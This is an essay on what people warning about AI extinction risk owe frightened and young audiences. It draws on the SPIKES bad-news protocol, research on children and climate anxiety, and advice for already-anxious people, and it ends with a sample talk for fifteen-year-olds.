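One advantage of a community is that someone may hear of a plan in time. In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in nearly two-thirds of cases the offender had told family or friends that he intended to engage in terrorism. Strangers on a forum are harder to help than relatives, though, and moderators can't call the police over every dark remark. Stop AI's firm answer kept talk of violence off its forum, but once the man it was addressed to stopped posting, nobody there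 could see what he said next.

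## What do advocates owe anxious and young audiences?

Although violent listeners are very rare, many listeners are frightened, and some of those are children. An advocate who tells the public that AI may kill everyone should expect to reach them. Honesty already requires her not to misstate the odds. She may owe frightened people more, but every further duty has drawbacks, and some could make a true warning harder to give.

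### Seven candidate duties

The duty to state uncertainty is the least controversial. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists p(doom) figures from 10–20% for Hinton to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quotes Hinton as saying that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." A teenager who has seen only Yampolskiy's figure needs to hear about the others. But uncertainty doesn't always calm people. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a woman called Bella who can't tell whether she has one year left or five, and not knowing makes her more anxious. A speaker should state uncertainty because it is true, whether or not it comforts anyone. A speaker who puts the risk at 95% should give that number before the caveats, or the audience may think her estimate is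 50%.

Advocates can mark their feelings as their own with very little effort. A listener who accepts the same forecast is freer to feel something else after hearing "I'm terrified" than after hearing "this is terrifying." A person who sees smoke should report it as a fact, but she can still describe the terror as her own.

The research on efficacy gives advocates a reason to offer people a real way to act. But a campaigner may have nothing useful for a fifteen-year-old to do, and may be tempted to invent something. Bad suggestions can also backfire. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz warned that people who take jobs in AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, which he thinks makes the danger worse. An advocate who knows of no good action for an audience should say so.

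A teacher can easily take questions in a classroom, but a writer will find it close to impossible under a post with thousands of replies. She can at least link to a place where people answer questions, preferably one where some people disagree with her.

Advocates who fit their message to the hearer's age can't assume that the youngest will be the most upset. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Joanne Cantor, Barbara Wilson and Cynthia Hoffner surveyed people by telephone the following night and found that the film had disturbed children under twelve much less than teenagers, and parents most of all. Small children fear monsters they can see, but fearing fallout takes some knowledge of the world. Superintelligence is even more abstract, and fifteen may be close to the worst age to hear about it, because a fifteen-year-old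 can follow the argument but is too young to vote.

A helpline number under an argument can suggest that anyone who accepts the argument is ill. Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational, and she came away more anxious and feeling that nobody understood her. A speaker can reduce this problem by saying that the help is for panic and sleeplessness, which a counselor can treat without having any opinion about AI.

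A duty not to recruit people in distress would hurt campaigns most, because people are readiest to join when they are distressed. American rules give a customer three business days to cancel many purchases from a door-to-door salesman. A nineteen-year-old who has just decided to leave college over a speech deserves at least as long to reconsider. But distress can also lead to something good. One PauseAI volunteer in Arizona spent an evening sobbing in the shower, resolved that evening to do whatever seemed most useful, and then founded a local group. The volunteer began by handing out flyers, which anyone can stop doing the next day. A campaign could sensibly offer a distressed newcomer that kind of task and refuse to discuss anything harder to undo until later.

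### Paternalism, the right to know and the right to grieve

Some people will call all of this paternalistic. An advocate can't know which strangers are fragile, and if she writes for the most fragile one she can imagine, she treats millions of adults as if they were fragile too. She may also soften the warning so much that nobody takes it in. If the danger is real, a teenager's interest in surviving is much greater than her interest in avoiding a week of distress.

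This is a strong objection to vagueness and euphemism, but a weaker one to the seven duties, since none of them requires a speaker to lower her estimate and several require her to say more. Doctors had a similar argument. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, recall that around 2000 many cancer doctors felt pressure to withhold bad news for fear of diminishing hope. The reformers taught doctors how to tell patients the truth without asking them to leave any of it out.

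The young also have the most at stake. A fifteen-year-old can expect to live another sixty years or more, and a seventy-year-old perhaps fifteen. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to seek and receive information and to be heard on matters that affect them. Greta Thunberg has said that after learning about climate change she became depressed at eleven and stopped talking and eating. At fifteen she began the school strike that made her famous. It would be hard to argue that adults should have kept the facts from her, or that the facts did her no harm. Adults who tell a child about a threat like this should check how the child is coping afterward.

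Speakers are entitled to grieve, too. A man crying about his daughter's future shouldn't have to finish with a list of resources. But his right to grieve doesn't entitle him to any particular audience. He can grieve with friends, or at a gathering where people know what to expect. If a school invites him, the organizers can do most of what the students need, such as briefing the counselor and moderating questions. The people who arrange and publicize a speech have a greater duty to the audience than a speaker in tears does, at least until he asks the audience for something.

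### How doctors deliver bad news

SPIKES is a six-step protocol that Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000 to help cancer doctors give bad news. *How to Effectively Communicate Dismal Diagnoses in Dermatology and Venereology* gives the protocol's main idea as "Before you tell, ask."

| Step | What the doctor does | What is left in a public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a quiet, private room, sits down and silences devices | A speaker can choose the venue. A writer can't stop someone from reading alone at 2 a.m. |
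| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands | A teacher can ask a class. A writer has to guess. |
| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know | A notice at the top, which offers all or nothing |
| Knowledge | Signals that hard news is coming, then gives it in plain words and checks that the patient follows | Nearly everything except the checking |
| Emotion | Names the feeling, accepts it and allows silence | Some of this is possible in a room, almost none in a post |
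| Strategy and summary | Agrees on next steps that suit the patient's own goals | General suggestions that suit some listeners and not others |

Knowledge, the step in which doctors give the news, is the part of the SPIKES protocol that applies best to warnings about AI. McCollom and Tsang tell doctors to avoid both overly technical terms and blunt statements that isolate the patient. Speakers on AI have trouble with both, since laypeople learn very little from "autonomy risks" and are left alone with the news by "everyone dies".

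The hosts of the Bankless podcast gave listeners a chance to opt out, telling them to stop there if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. Such notices seem to do little. A 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet found that trigger warnings made people more anxious beforehand, didn't make the material less upsetting, and didn't reliably lead people to avoid it. A notice is still honest, and a few readers will be glad of it, but it doesn't fulfill all of a writer's obligations to her audience.

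In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, cancer patients thought the SPIKES protocol could build trust and prevent misunderstandings, but some worried that a doctor who followed strict steps would seem more distant. Advocates who recite a list of caveats could easily seem distant too.

Like advocates, doctors are increasingly absent when people read frightening news. Hospitals' online systems can release test results automatically, so some patients read that their cancer has returned before they have spoken to anyone. McCollom and Tsang suggest settling in advance how a patient wants to get results, and naming someone else to open them if the patient is anxious. A family can similarly agree in advance whom a child will talk to when something online scares her.

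The comparison fails when the forecast is near-certain extinction. Under SPIKES, doctors are supposed to stress that there are always care options, even when they can't treat the cancer, but extinction has no equivalent of palliative care. A speaker who puts the risk at 10% is closer to a doctor describing a dangerous illness that most patients survive. Unlike most doctors giving a diagnosis, a person who warns of extinction also expects to share the fate she describes, and she may be too frightened to steady her audience as the protocol requires.

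### Talking with children

The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to begin a conversation about frightening news by asking what the child has already heard. This Perception step matters just as much with AI, because a ten-year-old who asks about "the AI thing" may mean extinction, a fake video or her father's job.

Most published advice on children and AI is about using AI. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests asking how AI products work, why companies built them that way and how they make a child feel. PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026), which came out four weeks after Coxon resigned, gives tips for parents of young children who use AI. Children's Mercy (2026), a children's hospital in Kansas City, recommends "honest conversations and a little healthy skepticism." In Michigan Public's *How to talk to your teen about AI* (2025), the education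 researcher Marc Watkins says parents should start talking about AI when their children are in elementary school, before they encounter it through friends.

The method applies to extinction better than the timing does. In the 1990s David Sobel, who writes about environmental education, proposed that teachers allow "no tragedies before fourth grade," or about age nine. The two rules are compatible, because a six-year-old can learn what a chatbot is, and that it makes mistakes, without learning that some researchers think later AI systems will cause human extinction.

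Research on climate change gives some guidance about tone. In a 2015 study of Swedish high school students, Maria Ojala distinguished constructive hope, which was associated with doing more for the environment, from hope that rested on denying the problem. Students with constructive hope tended to say that their teachers accepted negative emotions and talked about solutions, while those whose hope rested on denial tended to describe teachers who didn't take emotions seriously and were gloomy about the future. These are correlations, and students' moods may affect how they describe their teachers. Still, the pattern is evidence against both dismissing a child's fear and adding to it.

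Some of the advice that followed the September warnings tends to play down the danger. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let’s have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, begin with Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could end the human race, and want schools and parents to help children feel at ease with AI. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, fear that gloomy talk about AI will stop people from noticing "what is beginning to go right." Children should hear about medical advances, but ease is a strange goal if the danger is real. A child who later reads what Hubinger wrote may wonder why her parents left it out.

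Mowshowitz's answer is better. He thought in 2023 that human-level AI, if it came reasonably soon, would very likely end in catastrophe, and he has children. He wouldn't hide this from them any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war, but he thought it unhelpful to tell a child "you may not get to grow up" or to emphasize it. He wrote that kids should still get to be kids. His approach depends on the child asking, and a quiet child may not, so a parent who notices bad sleep or odd jokes about the end of the world should probably ask first.

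Parents often want to say "you're safe," but a parent who believes the warnings can't quite promise that. She can truthfully say that human extinction isn't going to happen tonight, which may be most of what a nine-year-old wants to know at bedtime. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years comes to about one chance in 35,000 a day, and few people who fear superintelligence think it already exists.

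### Advice for people who are already frightened

The Arizona volunteer tells every newcomer to PauseAI that normal mental health advice still applies. The volunteer reasons that nobody can emotionally grasp the end of the world, so the usual tools for anxiety and grief work as well here as elsewhere. The volunteer advises newcomers to listen to professionals and to the people who love them, and tells them that "action is the antidote to anxiety." The advice for anyone in an acute crisis is to put getting well first, because "the work will continue to be done while you recover."

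That last clause may be the kindest thing written on the subject, since it tells frightened people that the world doesn't depend on them alone. The slogan about action is less reliable. The volunteer, who thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, reports being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't." The anxiety is now about presentations and talking to strangers rather than extinction, which is probably an improvement. The work also led to a state representative drafting an AI transparency bill after one meeting. But few people can expect that from their first meeting, and a newcomer who gets no reply from a legislator may need another source of calm.

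Under the heading "Normal Life is Worth Living," Mowshowitz recommends having children and saving for retirement, largely as one otherwise would. Soares doesn't save, but Mowshowitz points out that an American can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax, so saving costs little even if things get strange. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for perhaps a month. He adds that a normal future could still happen, and that people who haven't prepared for one will find this stressful.

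One of his reassurances in 2023 was that AI could plausibly level off at systems not much more powerful than those of the time, but AI has since gone far beyond them. His practical advice mostly still applies, because it doesn't assume that the danger is small.

On LessWrong, Scammell and DivineMango keep a list of eight therapists and a dozen coaches. Many of them know something about AI safety, which should spare clients an experience like Bella's. Scammell and DivineMango advise people with serious problems to see a therapist rather than a coach. The therapists who give a price mostly charge $100 to $150 a session, and several are in Europe. The list may suit a researcher, but a fifteen-year-old can't use it without a parent. Ordinary therapists may soon need to know something about AI safety too, since their clients now also bring up AI.

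The collection also shows how advice that steadies one reader can hurt another. It recommends Yudkowsky's idea of "heroic responsibility," on which whatever happens is always your fault, to people who feel helpless, but warns that others may crumble under it. One commenter took the idea seriously and came to feel personally responsible for the possible destruction of the world. The commenter thought anyone who really believed the idea would conclude that they were evil, even partly demonic. Another commenter defended a milder version, in which you didn't make the mess but choose to clean it up. The milder version is fine for an adult who can do something about the problem, but nobody should offer either version to a distressed teenager.

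Peer support varies just as much. Somebody who was having nightmares about dying from AI within five years asked strangers online for help. One person, who seemed to work in psychiatry, replied that they had once treated a client for this fear and that talking had helped, although it couldn't remove the danger. Another asked whether the poster had read any opposing arguments. A third said nobody could do anything unless they were a billionaire. An advocate who sends frightened readers to a forum should check what those readers will find there.

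### A post for colleagues, read by a fifteen-year-old

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder stopped in her tracks as she scrolled through the insiders' warnings, just after dropping her children off at elementary school. Coxon had addressed part of his thread to researchers at AI companies, and Hubinger was answering a colleague. Neither was writing to parents, let alone to children who might see the posts on their phones.

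Writers can often foresee who will read them. Coxon's words appeared in a newspaper exclusive minutes before he posted his thread, so he must have expected strangers to read it, even if he didn't expect so many. Yudkowsky had less reason in 2022 to expect teenagers on a specialist forum. The size of the audience also matters. If one reader in 1,000 badly needs to hear that most specialists give lower odds, a writer can leave that out of an email to thirty colleagues, but a post read by 20 million people will reach 20,000 who need it.

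People also crop what they share, so a qualification in the next sentence may be left out. The odds are harder to remove from "I put the chance that AI kills everyone at a bit over 10%" than from a passage that makes a flat statement about AI killing all humans and gives the odds later.

Journalists have fewer excuses, because writing for strangers is their job. The summary of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) says that, according to people in the industry, AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade." It says "could" but gives no odds, and many people will read only the summary. In 1983 the ABC network sent out viewers' guides to *The Day After*, set up telephone lines with counselors and followed the film with a live discussion. Adding two sentences and a helpline to the end of an article would cost a newsroom much less.

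Platforms, not writers, control how often a frightened child sees the same thing again. In December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on X and other large platforms, but friends can still send them screenshots. A platform that hid all talk of extinction from minors would be deciding which political warnings they may read, and by the same logic it could have hidden the climate science that moved Thunberg. It would be more reasonable for platforms to let teenagers find such posts without recommending many more.

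Unlike a public warning, parents can ask a child what she has understood and how much she wants to know, and they can notice when she goes quiet. They are the best people to do this, but some are as frightened as their children, some will laugh, and some children have nobody to ask. A post may be all the guidance those children get, so its writer still owes them something, even though she never meant them to read it.

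### One passage for a school

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky told readers, "don't get your heart set on that 'not die at all' business." He advised them not to put all their emotion into "a reward you probably won't get," and to focus on dying with dignity, which they could achieve. "Probably" is milder than the rest of the post, where he rounds humanity's chances of survival to 0%, so a faithful version of his message has to keep the near-certainty.

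Suppose a speaker who shares his view is addressing fifteen-year-olds. Their teacher has told them the subject in advance and let anyone who wished stay away. The speaker might say:

> This is going to be hard to hear. I think AI will almost certainly kill everyone. That is my own judgment, and I can't prove it. Most people who study this danger think we have a much better chance than I do. In a survey of 59 of them earlier this year, the middle answer was one chance in four that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future this century, from any cause. I hope they're right. I try not to pin all my hopes on our surviving. I still go to work, because what people do now could improve our chances a little, and I'd be proud of that however it ends. You may feel differently, or not feel much at all. It isn't your job to fix this. If you'd like to help, you can tell the people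 who represent you what you think, even though you can't vote yet. I hope you won't make any big decisions because of what I said today. If it keeps you awake, you can talk to someone at home or to your school counselor, who knows why I'm here. Next you'll hear from a colleague of mine who thinks I'm wrong, and then we have half an hour for questions. You can write yours on a card without your name.

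The rewrite leaves out the word "dignity" because it would probably make students think, as Ladish did, of a patient who has stopped fighting. The rewrite is several times as long as the original, and nobody would share it. The speaker also can't offer the trust that Ojala's happier twelve-year-olds had, that capable people were dealing with the problem, because he doesn't believe they are. The most he can honestly do is let the students hear from an adult who does believe it.

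Some teachers would still refuse to allow the second sentence in a class of fifteen-year-olds, and they would be right to refuse it in a class of twelve-year-olds. A speaker who puts the risk at 10% could begin, "I think there is about one chance in ten that AI kills everyone," and would have no reason to tell the class not to pin their hopes on surviving.
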